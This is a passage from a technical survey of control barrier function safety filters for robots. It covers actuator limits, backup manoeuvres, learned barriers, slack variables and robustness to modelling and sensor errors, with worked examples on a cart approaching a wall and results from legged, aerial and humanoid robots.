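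λ ≥ α + σc/(4β).

With α = 1 per second, σ = 10 s/m and β = 1, the filter limits the cart's commanded speed to d − 0.1 m/s, which falls to zero 10 cm before the wall. If V decays at a rate of λ = 6 per second, c can be 2, and the guarantee covers states in which the squared speed error is at most 2d. Half a metre from the wall, the actual speed may therefore differ from the command by up to 1 m/s. A smaller λ shrinks this set, and when λ is no greater than α, the theorem gives no guarantee. A tracking error that never decays to zero also violates the theorem's assumptions and requires the robust margins discussed later.

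The filter doesn't need a formula for V. For a tracking controller that is a black box or a learned module, Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest starting with small values of α and σ and increasing them until the robot performs well enough. This is sensible tuning, but it doesn't verify the theorem's condition, because λ and β remain unknown.

The approach was tested on a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a humanoid Unitree G1, with balls rolling towards them. Each robot builds a map of occupied space from laser scans and solves Poisson's equation to obtain a smooth function h that is zero at obstacle surfaces and positive in free space. A predictive filter plans a short sequence of velocities, and a faster quadratic program corrects the first of them. The table gives the share of trials without a collision for each filter alone and for both together.

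| Test | Predictive only | Quadratic program only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, one slow ball | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Go2, one fast ball | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Go2, two balls | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Go2, three balls | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| G1, one ball | 60% | 100% | 100% |

There were few trials, probably about ten per entry, so differences of 10 or 20 percentage points mean little. The pattern for fast balls is clearer. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the quadratic program's failures to its short-sightedness and to the reduced model, which has no speed limit. The filter could command an escape too fast for the robot.

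### When the safety condition is a matrix

Some safety conditions involve a matrix. For example, a robot that estimates its position from its distances to several beacons needs measurements that determine its position well in every direction. A matrix can represent the information in these measurements, with each eigenvalue measuring the strength of the information in one direction. The safety condition is that the smallest eigenvalue stays above a threshold.

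The smallest eigenvalue of a matrix H(x) could serve as an ordinary h, but it has kinks where two eigenvalues cross. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Gessow, Ong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full matrix and requires it to remain positive semidefinite, with no negative eigenvalues. It applies the high-order recursion to matrices, which gives a sequence Ψ₁ = H, Ψ₂, …, Ψ_r. The filter becomes a semidefinite program, an optimisation with a matrix inequality in place of the quadratic program's scalar one.

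Gessow and colleagues define matrix relative degree r to require that no command appears before the r-th derivative of H, and that some command can raise Ψ_r in every direction that belongs to its smallest eigenvalue. The second requirement is stronger than a nonzero coefficient in the r-th derivative, which is not enough for a matrix because a command may raise one eigenvalue and lower another.

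The cart between two walls shows what this means. Put the two separate safety functions, 1 − x and 1 + x, on the diagonal of a matrix. With a rate of 1 per second, the diagonal entries of Ψ₂ are

1 − x − ẋ and 1 + x + ẋ.

Acceleration to the right lowers the first entry and raises the second, so no command raises both. When the entries are equal, both are the smallest eigenvalue and the definition fails. But the entries always add up to 2, so when one is zero the other is 2, and a command only has to raise the one at zero.

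Gessow and colleagues therefore require matrix relative degree only near states where the smallest eigenvalue of Ψ_r is zero. They multiply the class K term by a factor ω ≥ 0 and make ω an optimization variable, so the larger eigenvalues can fall faster when necessary. Without ω, matrix relative degree would not guarantee a feasible command, because the barrier inequality applies in every direction, not only the most critical one.

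The theory assumes known dynamics and no limits on commands. Gessow and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on a robot with acceleration commands and three beacons, once with distance measurements and once with bearings. It kept the smallest eigenvalue above its threshold both times. The matrix version avoids the explicit eigenvalue derivatives that an earlier method needed for the same examples.

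### A barrier without a model

Every construction so far uses f and g, at least for a reduced model. Lanza and colleagues do without the equations of motion by borrowing from funnel control, a method that keeps a measured output, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, within a chosen distance of a reference trajectory.

For relative degree 2, let e be the deviation from the reference and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the chosen bounds for position and velocity. Lanza and colleagues define

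β₁ = e/ρ₁, β₂ = ė/ρ₂ + β₁/(1 − ‖β₁‖²),

and use the barrier b = ½(1 − ‖β₂‖²). The fraction in β₂ grows without limit as the deviation approaches its bound. To keep β₂ small, the robot must then be moving back towards the reference. Because β₂ contains the velocity, the command appears in its first derivative, so b is an ordinary barrier. The permitted commands are

u = −(2λ/ρ₂) β₂/(1 − ‖β₂‖²),

where λ can take any value between two positive limits that the designer chooses. No mass, friction or gravity term appears in this formula.

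For the cart between two walls, with the centre as the reference and both bounds equal to 1, β₂ = ẋ + x/(1 − x²). The safe set now contains the centre only at speeds below 1 m/s, whereas the high-order set contained it at any speed. The command there is about −9.5λ at 0.9 m/s, and its magnitude grows without limit as the speed approaches 1 m/s.

The method still needs structural knowledge of the robot. The number of commands must equal the number of outputs, and the matrix that multiplies the command must be positive definite, which means that each combination of commands accelerates the outputs in roughly its own direction. Any internal state must stay bounded as long as the outputs and their derivatives do. The controller also needs measurements of the outputs and their first r − 1 derivatives, and the motion must start inside the funnel.

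The method also gives a learned policy less freedom than a quadratic program does. At each instant the permitted commands lie on a single line, even if the robot has seven motors, and the filter can adjust only the position along that line. By the theorem, the commands stay bounded, but the bound depends on the unknown dynamics, so an engineer cannot calculate it beforehand and compare it with what the motors can deliver.

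Lanza and colleagues simulated the Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm, and allowed a deviation of 0.01 from the planned joint angles. Every 5 milliseconds, the controller chose the λ that brought the torques closest to a separate oscillating reference, of a kind that could help identify the arm's dynamics. The arm stayed within the funnel throughout, and its torques followed the reference closely when it was far from the funnel's edge.

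## What happens when the motors cannot deliver the correction?

The filters so far could require any acceleration. Real brakes have a limit, and a barrier condition that some unlimited command always satisfies may have no solution within it. Suppose the cart's brakes can deliver at most 5 m/s², so u ≥ −5, and the filter uses the exponential barrier with both rates at 2 per second:

u ≤ 4d − 4v.

The permitted set contains every state with v ≤ 2d. A cart five metres from the wall at 10 m/s is on the edge of that set, so it counts as safe, but the barrier condition there requires 20 m/s² of braking. Even at the motors' maximum braking of 5 m/s², the cart needs 10²/(2·5) = 10 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

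The filter can also cause an avoidable collision. Suppose a policy holds the cart at 10 m/s from far away. The filter starts to intervene ten metres from the wall, the last point at which full braking would stop the cart in time. But it brakes gently at first because the condition does not include the motors' braking limit. After 0.18 seconds, the braking required by the condition exceeds that limit of 5 m/s², and the quadratic program has no solution. Even if the engineer has programmed the cart to brake fully in that case, it hits the wall at 2.8 m/s.

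*A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes infeasible programs to weak actuators, a barrier function that does not suit the dynamics, and badly chosen parameters. The parameters alone can make the same filter's program infeasible. When the cart is 4 metres from the wall and moving at 6 m/s, the filter requires 8 m/s² of braking, which is more than the motors can deliver, so the program has no solution even though full braking would stop the cart in 3.6 metres.

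### The stopping distance as a barrier

For the cart, the remedy is to put the stopping distance into the safety function. If a is the strongest available braking, let

h = d − v²/(2a)

while the cart approaches the wall, and h = d while it stands still or backs away. Backstepping produced the first formula earlier, with a free parameter μ in place of the brake limit. Its derivative during an approach is

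ḣ = −v(1 + u/a).

Full braking, u = −a, gives ḣ = 0. That satisfies ḣ ≥ −γh wherever h ≥ 0, so every state in the set has a passing command that the brakes can deliver. Solving the condition for u gives

u ≤ −a + aγh/v.

With γ = 1 per second, a cart moving at 10 m/s may hold its speed 20 metres from the wall. At 15 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 metres it must brake at the full 5 m/s². The set is also as large as possible, because a cart with h < 0 will hit the wall however hard it brakes. But the condition has no solution just outside the set, so a cart that noise has pushed out of the set has no guarantee of returning.

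Xiao and Belta note that earlier work on cruise control handled limited brakes this way. They object that it adds another complicated constraint, and that an engineer may only be able to approximate the minimum braking distance when the dynamics are nonlinear.

### Lower gains

Their alternative is to keep the high-order barrier and reduce its gains, which for the cart with linear functions means lower rates. The limit on u can be written as

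u ≤ p₂(p₁d − v) − p₁v.

The first term is zero on the edge of the permitted set, where v = p₁d, and positive inside it. The filter therefore never requires more braking than p₁v, whatever the value of p₂. With p₁ = 2 per second, brakes of 5 m/s² are enough throughout the permitted set only at speeds up to 2.5 m/s. With p₁ = 0.5 per second, they are enough up to 10 m/s, provided a separate limit keeps the cart from going faster.

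But the permitted set now requires d ≥ 2v, with d in metres and v in metres per second. At 10 m/s the cart must be at least 20 metres away, twice its stopping distance. At 2 m/s it must be at least 4 metres away, although it could stop in 0.4 metres. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, but the required distance grows only linearly, so a limit that is safe at the highest speed is much too conservative at low speeds.

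Xiao and Belta's invariance proof does not show that the brakes can deliver the commands it relies on. Their cruise-control simulation left the braking limit out of the quadratic program and relied on the lowered gains to respect it. The simulation tested only one starting state, and others can require harder braking. With both rates at 1 per second and a policy that never brakes, a cart that starts 15 metres away at 10 m/s needs braking of 5 m/s² at first and less afterwards. At 7 metres and 7 m/s, which is also in the permitted set, the same filter requires 7 m/s².

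The condition remains a single linear inequality no matter how many state variables the robot has, but checking that the motors can satisfy it at every state becomes hard in high dimensions.

### Backup manoeuvres

The general task is to find a subset of the constraint set that is controlled invariant within the motors' limits. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls the largest such subset the maximal safe set. For the cart, this is the stopping-distance set, but for few robots does the set have such a simple formula. Wang and colleagues simulate a car that must never drive slower than 0.1 m/s on a small race track. Because it cannot stop, it stays safe only if it can steer through the next bend.

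One way to construct an invariant subset is to choose a manoeuvre that might keep the robot safe, such as braking or swerving, and find the states from which it does. Ames and colleagues define h(x) as the lowest value the original safety function would reach if the robot carried out the manoeuvre from x onwards. If the safety function is distance and the manoeuvre is full braking to a standstill, this gives the cart's h = d − v²/(2a). They prove, under smoothness and uniqueness conditions, that h is a control barrier function and that the manoeuvre's command always satisfies the barrier condition.

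When no formula exists, the filter has to simulate the manoeuvre, but only up to a finite time T. *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems* (Singletary, 2022) describes the usual solution, which is to add a backup set, a small set of states that the backup controller is known to keep invariant. A state is acceptable if the simulated trajectory satisfies the constraints up to time T and ends in the backup set.

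The acceptable states form an invariant set under the backup controller. If the robot starts in an acceptable state and follows the backup manoeuvre for one second, the rest of the simulated trajectory still satisfies the constraints. A new simulation of the same length runs one second further, and the robot spends that second in the backup set, which it cannot leave. The new state is therefore acceptable too. The argument does not depend on a formula for the set's shape.

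To filter a learned policy's command, the computer also calculates how a small change in the current state would shift each point of the simulated trajectory. These sensitivities turn the barrier conditions on future states into linear inequalities in the present command. They also remove the problem of high relative degree, because braking immediately changes the distance at which the backup manoeuvre would end, even though it cannot immediately change the cart's present distance.

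A continuous trajectory must satisfy infinitely many inequalities, but a computer checks only some of them. Singletary proves that the rest also hold if the checked ones hold by a sufficient margin. This margin is half the time between checked points, multiplied by the greatest rate at which the state can change and by the steepest slope of h. For a cart with a top speed of 10 m/s and a checked point every tenth of a second, the margin is roughly half a metre.

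Singletary applied the method in simulation to a six-joint industrial arm working near a person. The state has 13 variables, counting the joint angles, joint speeds and time. The backup manoeuvre folds the arm into a narrow vertical region that people cannot enter. In the model, the region the person might occupy grows at a maximum walking speed. The method needs only numerical values of the dynamics and their derivatives, so it suits an arm whose equations are too long to write out.

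For a fixed horizon, a very small backup set makes the filter conservative, as Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) write in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*. If the cart's backup set contains only states at rest, a one-second simulation of full braking covers speeds up to 5 m/s, since a faster cart is still moving when the simulation ends. A two-second simulation covers speeds up to 10 m/s. According to Singletary, the size of the backup set does not affect the size of the resulting safe set, so a very conservative choice will do. This is closer to true for longer horizons, where the backup set matters less and the manoeuvre matters more. A backup controller that brakes at only 2 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s, whatever the horizon.

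### Learning the backup manoeuvre

A reinforcement learning algorithm can search for a better manoeuvre than an engineer would design. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) does this without verifying the neural network. Near an equilibrium, a linear controller is proven to keep the robot inside a small base set. Outside that set, a learned policy steers the robot back. During training, the policy earns a reward only when it first reaches the base set without a violation, and the reward is smaller the more steps it takes.

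If the learned policy is poor in some region, the simulated manoeuvre fails there and the safe set excludes that region. Learning errors therefore shrink the set without making it unsafe. In a second phase, Yun and colleagues train the task policy with the backup filter as its last layer.

Their harder test used a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables and limits on thrust and rotation rates. The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 metres while staying below a ceiling at three metres, so perfect tracking was impossible. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

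| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for violations, no filter | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| High-order barrier filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Backup filter, hand-designed manoeuvre | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Backup filter, learned manoeuvre | 100% | 0.59 m |

The learned manoeuvre succeeded from 84 percent of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60 percent for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, it succeeded from 69.3 percent of states, compared with 35.5 percent. The high-order filter did badly partly because it could correct only the thrust, since rotation rates affect the altitude at a later derivative than thrust does. The backup filter could also turn the quadrotor over.

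Yun and colleagues could compare the learned set with a numerical approximation of the maximal set for a simpler vehicle with three state variables. With a longer horizon, the learned set covered 98.18 percent of the maximal set on the cross-section at 5 m/s.

The guarantee depends on the filter staying in place. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training, no quadrotor episode was safe. When they added it to a policy trained without it, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41 to 45 percent worse.

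One decision took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The computation needed for the sensitivities grows with the cube of the number of state variables, far slower than the exponential growth of methods that divide the state space into a grid. The proof assumes a known model without disturbances and a start inside the set. The simulations met these assumptions, so their perfect safety record confirms that the implementation works but is little evidence of how safe a real quadrotor would be.

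### Searching for a polynomial

Sum-of-squares programming looks for an explicit formula for h. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative, and a computer can search for such a sum by solving a semidefinite program. Ames and colleagues use this to certify a polynomial h, given the original safety function ρ and a backup controller β that respects the motors' limits. Two expressions must be sums of squares:

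−h − ε + s₁ρ and L_f h + (L_g h)β + γh − s₂h.

Here ε and γ are positive constants, and s₁ and s₂ are sums of squares. The first condition ensures that h is negative wherever ρ is negative, so the safe set contains no forbidden state. The second condition ensures that β satisfies the barrier inequality wherever h is zero or positive.

For the cart, one can check this by hand with ρ = d, β = −5 and h = d − v²/10 − 0.01, the stopping-distance barrier with a one-centimetre margin. With ε = 0.01, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = γ, the first expression is v²/10 and the second is zero. Both are sums of squares, so the certificate holds for every state in the set, without testing states on a grid or running a simulation.

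Finding h is harder than checking it. The unknown h is multiplied by the unknowns s₂ and γ, so the search is no longer convex. The usual approach is to fix some of the unknowns, solve for the others, and alternate.

Chun and colleagues use this kind of search to enlarge a backup set. They look for a polynomial controller that stays within the command limits and steers every state in a larger set back to the original set in a fixed time. Under additional containment conditions, they prove that the larger set is also a valid backup set. The alternating search generally finds only a local optimum, so an even larger set may exist.

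The dynamics must also be polynomial. If an engineer replaces the sines and cosines in a robot arm's dynamics with polynomials, the certificate applies to that approximation. The programs grow quickly with the number of variables, since a polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 2,380 in thirteen. Chun and colleagues leave scaling to future work.

### Value functions from reachability

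Hamilton–Jacobi reachability dispenses with a chosen manoeuvre and computes the best possible one. Its value function is

V(x) = the largest achievable minimum of ρ along a trajectory from x,

where the maximum is over all command signals within the limits. If V(x) is negative, every permitted sequence of commands eventually violates the constraint. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form the maximal safe set. For the cart, V is again the stopping-distance function.

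A solver usually computes V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 grid points and the 13-variable arm would need 10²⁶. Wang and colleagues recommend numerical reachability for systems with few state variables and a known model because it comes closest to the maximal set. For larger systems, they recommend learning-based methods.

Neural networks avoid the grid, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. However, the proof for the exact value function does not extend to its neural approximation. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method, which learns how much total disturbance it would take to make a fallback controller fail. Its theorems apply to the exact value, and the paper tests the learned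 value only by experiment.

The form of the network can preserve part of the guarantee. Derajić trains a network to predict only the difference between the distance to an obstacle and the value function, which is never negative. Subtracting this correction can only lower h, so no prediction error can place a mapped obstacle inside the safe set. The predicted correction can still be too small, however. For the cart at five metres and 10 m/s, the true correction is ten metres. If the network predicted four, h would be 1 and the cart would be classified as safe even though it can no longer avoid the collision.

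Derajić's first four methods learn from grid solutions, so they apply only to simple robot models. In simulations and hardware experiments with ground and aerial robots, they avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed alternatives. The fifth method replaces the grid with a search over extreme commands, such as full braking and full acceleration. This works because the barrier's rate of change is linear in the command, so its maximum over a box of permitted commands lies at a corner. The method provides training data for systems with up to 13 state variables, but it still yields only barrier candidates.

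### Constraints that conflict with each other

Two barriers can each be valid within the motors' limits and still leave no command that satisfies both. Suppose a second vehicle follows the cart at the same speed with almost no gap, and its brakes can deliver only 2 m/s². If the cart must brake at 3 m/s² or more to avoid the wall, one of the two collisions is unavoidable. To avoid both, the cart must start braking earlier, because stopping from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 25 metres instead of 10 metres. The safe set for both constraints is therefore smaller than the overlap of the two separate sets.

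*SafeSpace* calls barriers compatible at a state if a single admissible command satisfies all of them at that state, and derives its safety theorem from this condition. Merging the barriers into one, for instance by taking their minimum, does not establish that they are compatible. According to *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025), early attempts to combine barriers did not settle whether they were compatible, and later proofs covered special cases such as linear systems or wheeled robots avoiding circular obstacles.

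Backup manoeuvres avoid the problem because the filter checks one trajectory against every constraint, so the manoeuvre's command satisfies all the conditions together. Yun and colleagues added two side walls to the quadrotor's ceiling, redesigned the base set and retrained the policies. All 10,000 test episodes remained safe. The number of inequalities rose from 110 to 312, while the time per decision rose by about a third. However, the set of states from which one manoeuvre satisfies every constraint may be small or empty.

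### What a slack variable gives up

Many filters keep the program solvable by letting it violate the barrier condition at a price:

minimise (u − u_des)² + ρδ², subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h) − δ and the motors' limits.

The slack δ ≥ 0 measures the violation, and ρ now denotes its penalty weight. For a high-order barrier, δ relaxes the condition on the last derivative in the same way. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the weight as a way to adjust the balance between performance and safety.

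At five metres and 10 m/s, the exponential filter required u ≤ −20. If the policy outputs u = 0 and the weight is 0.1, the relaxed program commands braking of only 1.8 m/s², although the brakes could deliver 5. At weights of one third or more, it commands full braking, with δ = 15 m/s². The cart hits the wall in both cases, even though the solver returns a success status.

The program therefore always returns a command, but the invariance theorem no longer applies when δ is positive. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) makes the same objection to relaxed programs that combine safety with stability. Ames and colleagues instead put the slack on the condition that drives the robot towards its goal and keep the barrier condition strict, so when the two conflict, the robot gives up progress and stays safe. The program still has no solution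 when the barrier condition requires more than the motors can deliver.

For learned barriers, slack is often unavoidable because nobody has shown that the strict condition is always solvable. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) adds slack only to the learned barrier conditions, so the program still cannot choose a command outside the input limits. *V-OCBF* (2025), which accounts for the command limits when learning a barrier from recorded data, reports that the slack δ stayed close to zero throughout its experiments. This suggests that the barrier condition could be met within the motors' limits at the states the robots visited, but it does not show that the same is true at other states.

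The risk-budgeted framework also uses δ as a warning signal for its supervisory controller. But with a quadratic penalty, δ is positive whenever the policy's command fails the barrier condition, even if the motors could satisfy it. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, the stopping-distance barrier requires 2.5 m/s² of braking. If the policy proposes u = 0 and the weight is 1, the relaxed program brakes at 2 m/s². A larger weight shrinks this slack towards zero, but it cannot remove slack caused by the motors' limits. A warning based on such slack may come too late to act on. When the cart that began braking ten metres from the wall first needed more than 5 m/s², it could no longer avoid a collision.

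## How far can the robot leave the safe set when the model, the sensors or the timing are wrong?

So far we have assumed that the cart follows its equations exactly. A real cart may roll down a slope that nobody modelled, its wheels may slip, and its distance sensor may be off by several centimetres. If engineers can bound these errors, they can also bound how far the cart goes outside the safe set. To measure that distance, we again treat the wall as a painted line, so that d can become negative, and we assume for now that the cart can brake as hard as it needs to.

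### Where the proof breaks

Let Δ be the residual dynamics, the difference between the true motion and the nominal model:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + Δ.

By the chain rule, the rate of change of h gains one term:

ḣ = L_f h + L_g h u + δ, where δ = ∇h·Δ.

The filter keeps the modelled rate of change of h, L_f h + L_g h u, at or above −γh. The true rate ḣ is the modelled rate plus an error δ, so the filter guarantees only that ḣ ≥ −γh + δ. On the boundary, where h = 0, this becomes ḣ ≥ δ, so a negative δ can carry the robot out of the set.

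The earlier proof relied on the fact that e^(γt)h never decreases. With an error it can decrease, but a bound |δ| ≤ D limits the damage. For a robot that starts inside the set, integration gives

h(t) ≥ −(D/γ)(1 − e^(−γt)) ≥ −D/γ.

If the speed-commanded cart always moves towards the line 0.1 m/s faster than commanded, it can overshoot the line by up to 10 cm with γ = 1 per second and 2 cm with γ = 5 per second. A policy that keeps pushing forward brings the cart arbitrarily close to this limit. At the limit, the filter commands the cart to back away at 0.1 m/s, which cancels the error.

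Tan and colleagues, who build on the robustness results of Xu and colleagues, distinguish errors that vanish as the state returns to the set from errors that persist. The state can still approach the original set despite a vanishing error, but with a small persistent error it approaches a larger set that contains the original one.

Errors in g are harder to bound, because δ then depends on the command. Brakes that deliver 80 percent of the commanded force cause an error of 1 m/s² when the commanded deceleration is 5 m/s² and no error when it is zero.

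### Errors at every derivative

An exponential barrier of relative degree r differentiates h along the model r times, and the residual dynamics can add an error each time:

ν̇_(i−1) = ν_i − p_i ν_(i−1) + δ_i for i = 1, …, r.

The filter still keeps the modelled ν_r at or above zero. If |δ_i| ≤ D_i and all the functions start at or above zero, we can apply the D/γ bound to ν_(r−1), then to ν_(r−2), and so on down to h. The result is

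h ≥ −(D₁/p₁ + D₂/(p₁p₂) + … + D_r/(p₁p₂⋯p_r)).

For the acceleration-commanded cart, let w be the largest unmodelled acceleration and e the largest error in the approach speed. A downhill slope of about 6 degrees, for example, adds 1 m/s², and slipping wheels can make the cart approach faster than its wheel sensor indicates. The speed error enters ḋ directly, so D₁ = e. It also enters ν̇₁ through the term p₁ḋ, so D₂ = w + p₁e. The cart can therefore pass the line by at most

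w/(p₁p₂) + e(1/p₁ + 1/p₂).

If a distance sensor reads too high by b, the robot can go b further outside the safe set, because the filter enforces a boundary that lies b beyond the real one.

| Error | Overshoot | Both rates 2 per second | Both rates 0.5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodelled acceleration of 1 m/s² | w/(p₁p₂) | 0.25 m | 4 m |
| Speed error of 0.1 m/s | e(1/p₁ + 1/p₂) | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
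| Distance error of 0.15 m | b | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |

A constant error can push the robot all the way to these limits. On the slope, a cart with rates of 2 per second and a policy that keeps driving it toward the line stops 25 cm past the line. At that point the filter requires 1 m/s² of braking, which is just enough to hold the cart on the slope.

The slope changes the cart's acceleration, as the command does, but wheel slip acts one derivative earlier, on the rate at which the distance changes. Slip of 0.1 m/s moves the cart 10 mm closer in the first 100 milliseconds. An extra 1 m/s² of braking recovers only 5 mm in that time and needs 200 milliseconds to catch up. Control engineers call an error matched if it enters through the same channel as the command (the slope) and unmatched if it does not (the slip).

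### Weak brakes call for the wrong gains

High rates keep the overshoot small, but a cart with a top speed of 10 m/s and brakes of 5 m/s² is limited to a p₁ of 0.5 per second. If the engineer lowers both rates to 0.5 per second, the same slope causes an overshoot of 4 metres instead of 25 cm.

Lowering both p₁ and p₂ is unnecessary, because the strongest braking the filter requires, p₁v, does not depend on p₂. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 8 per second, the slope again accounts for only 25 cm. The speed error's contribution falls only from 40 to 21 cm, and it cannot fall below e/p₁, or 20 cm, however large p₂ is.

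The higher p₂ also makes the filter more sensitive to sensor noise. The measured speed is multiplied by p₁ + p₂ in the limit on u, so noise of 0.1 m/s now shifts the command by 0.85 m/s² instead of 0.1. The brakes also have to hold the cart against the slope while slowing it down, which can require p₁v + w in total. After countering the slope, they have only 4 m/s² left for the filter to use. At 10 m/s, the engineer therefore has to lower p₁ to 0.4 per second, and the cart must then be at least 25 metres away.

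The stopping-distance barrier has a similar weakness. It assumes that full braking slows the cart at 5 m/s², so a cart moving at 10 m/s is on the edge of the safe set when the line is 10 metres away. On the slope, full braking slows the cart at only 4 m/s², so it stops after 12.5 metres, 2.5 metres past the line. An engineer who knows about the possible slope can use 4 m/s² in the formula instead. This shrinks the safe set, but for a fast cart it is still much larger than the one the low rates allow.

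### Subtracting the worst case

If the error bound D is known, a robust control barrier function subtracts it from the modelled rate of change:

L_f h + L_g h u − D ≥ −γh.

The true ḣ is then at least −γh for every error within the bound, and the original set is forward invariant again. Jankovic (2018), in *Robust control barrier functions for constrained stabilization of nonlinear systems*, developed a correction of this kind, and Tan and colleagues carry it over to high-order barriers. They write the disturbance as p(x)ω, where the matrix p(x) gives the directions in which it can push and ω̄ bounds its size. The margin is then ‖L_pψ_(r−1)‖ω̄. (They print a plus sign before this term in the filter's condition, but the proof needs a minus.)

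On the acceleration-commanded cart, the robust filter is

u ≤ p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v − w.

With w = 1 m/s² and rates of 2 per second, the cart no longer crosses the line on the slope. But it stops 25 cm short of the line on a level floor, and 50 cm short if the floor slopes the other way. With rates of 0.5 per second, these distances are 4 and 8 metres. The correction prevents a possible overshoot, but the robot loses this space even when nothing goes wrong.

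Tan and colleagues' version requires the disturbance to appear in no earlier derivative than the command, so it does not cover slip. An engineer can handle slip by adding a margin at each derivative. For the cart, the permitted set becomes v ≤ p₁d − e, and the upper limit on u falls by a further (p₁ + p₂)e. This is easy when the bound e is constant. If e varies with the state, it must be smooth, because the next step differentiates it.

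The margin also has to fit within the motors' limits. A cart whose brakes deliver 0.5 m/s² cannot hold its position on the slope, whichever barrier is used. Even with adequate brakes, a valid control barrier function may stop being valid once the margin is subtracted.

The cart gives up some of its usable distance because the filter treats every disturbance as if it were at its worst. Wang and Xu (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use a disturbance observer, which estimates the disturbance while the robot runs by comparing the measured motion with the motion the model predicts. They then compensate for the estimate. If the observer recovers 0.9 m/s² of the slope's 1 m/s², the filter needs a margin only for the remaining 0.1 m/s², and on a level floor the cart gives up 2.5 cm instead of 25 cm. This works well for a long slope but less well for a sudden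 gust, which can push the robot out of the safe set before the estimate catches up. Wang and Xu treat two types of system separately, depending on whether the command or the disturbance has the higher relative degree. Engineers can also learn error bounds from recorded data, but the guarantee then depends on how good those bounds are.

### Accepting a slightly larger set

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, start from failures of barrier filters on real machines. Small sensing errors had caused cars to breach narrow lanes, and delays had led to collisions between flying robots. The usual remedy was a buffer, but no theory told engineers how large it should be. Their answer, input-to-state safety, guarantees a set that grows with the disturbance:

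h(x) + κ(‖δ_u‖) ≥ 0.

Here δ_u is an error added to the command, ‖δ_u‖ is its largest size over time, and κ is a class K function. A set is input-to-state safe if this larger set is forward invariant for every disturbance up to some limit. When the disturbance is zero, the original guarantee holds.

The D/γ bound already has this form, but only if a bounded error in the command causes a bounded error in ḣ. Kolathaya and Ames give an example in which it does not. The state obeys ẋ = −x + x²u and must stay at or below 2. With u = 0 the state decays, so this command satisfies the barrier condition everywhere. But if a constant error of 1 is added to the command when x = 2, the x² term makes the state rise faster and faster until it becomes infinite after about 0.7 time units.

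The repair adds L_g h, which here equals −x², to the command, so the correction is largest where an error in the command would do the most harm. The proof guarantees that x ≤ 2 + ‖δ_u‖²/4, or 2.25 for the error above. This bound is conservative, because with that error the repaired system moves back towards zero from every positive state.

Later filters put the correction into the barrier condition and give it an adjustable strength:

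L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −γh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε.

The error contributes L_g h δ_u to ḣ. Completing the square shows that this contribution is at least −‖L_g h‖²/ε − ε‖δ_u‖²/4. The margin absorbs the first, state-dependent term, which leaves an overshoot of at most ε‖δ_u‖²/(4γ).

Yamaguchi and colleagues' filter for speed commands used the same kind of term, which made the cart stop 10 cm before the line with γ = 1 per second and ε = 10 s/m. An error of 0.1 m/s uses up this margin, and an error of 0.2 m/s takes the cart 10 cm past the line. The engineer did not have to know the size of the error in advance, but nobody can say how large the guaranteed set is without knowing it.

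*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) favours keeping the robot within an enlarged set over keeping a fixed set invariant, which can make a controller overly cautious. This is reasonable when crossing the original boundary by a few centimetres does not matter. If that boundary is a wall, the engineer has to move it inwards by the expected overshoot, which makes the controller more cautious again. Kolathaya and Ames find the guarantee uninteresting for large disturbances, because the enlarged set then reaches far into the unsafe region.

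### A humanoid with the wrong mass

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, tested the method on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre humanoid weighing about 100 kg. The filter corrects joint velocities, which gives the barrier relative degree 1. A second controller converts the corrected velocities into torques that also keep the robot balanced. This controller's tracking error counts as the disturbance.

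In simulation, every link was 20 percent heavier than the controller's model assumed. Both hands had to follow circles that passed through the torso. Without a filter, the left hand penetrated the torso by more than 5 cm, and in a sideways walking test the feet overlapped by more than 3 cm. The new filter prevented both the penetration and the overlap.

Lee and colleagues then varied γ from 1 to 50 per second in the hand test and counted how many of the original collisions remained. An ordinary barrier on the velocities left about half of them at every setting. An exponential barrier inside the torque controller also left about half on average, but they excluded its runs at rates of 20 per second or less because the hands strayed too far from their circles. With ε = 10, the new filter left no collisions for γ up to 30, but collisions reappeared from 35 upwards because the velocity commands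 began to jitter near the boundary.

That last result is consistent with the overshoot formula, in which a larger γ reduces overshoot for a disturbance of fixed size. Here the disturbance is a tracking error, and a larger γ can increase it because it can make commands more abrupt and so harder to track.

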